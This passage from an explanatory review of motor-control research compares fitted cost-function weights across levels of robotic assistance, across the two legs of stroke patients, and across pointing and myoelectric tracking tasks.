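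The same 20 people then worked with four levels of assistance, from a robot that mainly saved its own effort to one that mainly saved the person's. As assistance increased, the average weight on position error fell, although the difference between the two lowest levels was not significant. People's ranking by this weight was similar at the three lower levels, with correlations above 0.5 between the lowest level and each of the next two. The ranking at full assistance was unrelated to the rankings at the other levels.

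When a robot helps, people can be expected to put in somewhat less effort even if their weights stay constant, because there is less error left to correct. The model accounts for this by treating the person and the robot as players in a game, each choosing the best response to the other. If the model were right and people's weights were constant, the fitted weight would have stayed the same at every level. It fell, so people cut back more than the model predicts for a constant weight. They may have cared less about errors that the robot was handling, or responded to the robot in a way that the model doesn't capture. Hafs and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out sensory and motor noise and tends to underestimate people's torque.

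The ranking is lost at full assistance because the robot does most of the work, which leaves people's contributions small, similar and hard to tell apart. A study that compared only full assistance with one of the lower levels would have found no sign of a trait, even though three of the four conditions showed one.

### Two legs of one person

Bečanović and colleagues provide the most direct case of weights that differ within a person. They studied two men who had had strokes and fitted separate weights to each man's affected and unaffected leg, using ten walking cycles. The relevant costs are muscle power and muscle activation, the fraction of a muscle's available active force that it is using. The last two columns give the error in the predicted muscle forces.

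| Leg | Man | Largest weights | Error with own weights | Error with the other man's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 1 | Peak activation 0.94 | 178 N | 184 N |
| Unaffected | 2 | Average squared activation (as a root) 0.47, power 0.27 | 205 N | 216 N |
| Affected | 1 | Power 0.56, average squared activation (as a root) 0.34 | 213 N | 283 N |
| Affected | 2 | Power 0.90 | 165 N | 257 N |

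In both men, activation had the largest weight in the unaffected leg and power had the largest in the affected leg. The weights for each man's affected leg were closer to those for the other man's affected leg than to those for his own unaffected leg. If the weights expressed one general preference of the person, they should have been similar in both legs.

For the unaffected legs, exchanging the men's weights raised the error by only 3% and 5%, even though the weights look very different. Minimising the activation of the hardest-working muscle and minimising average squared activation evidently lead to similar forces here, so the difference between the two sets of weights means little. For the affected legs, exchanging weights raised the error by 33% and 56%. The men's own weights had an advantage in all these comparisons because the researchers had fitted them to the same walking cycles,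 but that advantage was similar for all four legs and can't easily explain why the exchange raised the error so much more in the affected ones.

These differences could come from the muscles rather than from what the nervous system minimises. After a stroke, muscles can become spastic, meaning they resist being stretched quickly. Power was the only cost on the list that depended on muscle speed, so it may have received weight because no other cost could represent spasticity. Bečanović and colleagues warn that their weights may reflect the body's structure and the demands of walking as well as control. Because they studied only two men, they also can't say how much such weights usually vary between patients.

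### A cost of error that did carry over

In most of these studies, the weights or the predictions changed with the setting. Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, found that one part of the cost stayed the same, namely how fast the cost of an error grows with its size. They did not study how people trade error against effort.

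Konrad Kording and Daniel Wolpert earlier had people point with a finger, a task in which people's own errors were very small. Two cost functions described their behaviour well. One was a power function, which raises the error to some exponent. The other was an upside-down bell curve, which levels off, so that a very large error is hardly worse than a large one. Sensinger and colleagues asked 24 people to track a moving target with a cursor driven by electrical signals from their forearm muscles. This control is so noisy that typical errors were 30 to 45 times as large as in the pointing experiment.

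Both experiments inferred the cost from people's responses to lopsided random errors. Suppose the cursor lands 1 cm too low on 80% of occasions and 4 cm too high on the other 20%, so the average error is zero. Someone who minds the square of the error should leave the aim alone. Someone who minds the plain size of the error should aim 1 cm higher, which makes most attempts perfect and the rest worse. For an exponent $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the best upward shift $s$ satisfies

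$$0.8\,(1-s)^{\alpha-1}=0.2\,(4+s)^{\alpha-1}.$$

With an exponent of 1.69, the best shift is 0.41 cm. The amount by which people shift their aim therefore reveals the exponent.

The median exponent among the 24 people was 1.69, compared with 1.67 in the earlier experiment, and the middle half fell between 1.53 and 1.78. The bell curve also fitted both sets of data, but only if its width grew from 2.0 to 17.3 cm. Sensinger and colleagues concluded that a power function describes how people judge errors across a wide range of noise.

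The exponent had an advantage in this test because it has no units. If every error in the example becomes ten times as large, a person with an exponent of 1.69 should also shift exactly ten times as far, by 4.1 cm. This holds whether the person judges errors in absolute centimetres or relative to what is normal for the task, because rescaling a power function only multiplies the cost by a constant. With the bell curve, the two kinds of people would behave differently. Someone who judges errors in absolute centimetres would keep a width of 2 cm, which makes errors of 40 cm hardly worse than errors of 10 cm, and so should shift by almost the full 10 cm. The stable exponent is therefore compatible with people rescaling their costs for each task.

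The two experiments also tested different people. The agreement between their results suggests that the exponent is similar across groups and tasks, which supports a shared cost. It can't show whether someone with an exponent of 1.5 when pointing would have the same exponent when tracking.
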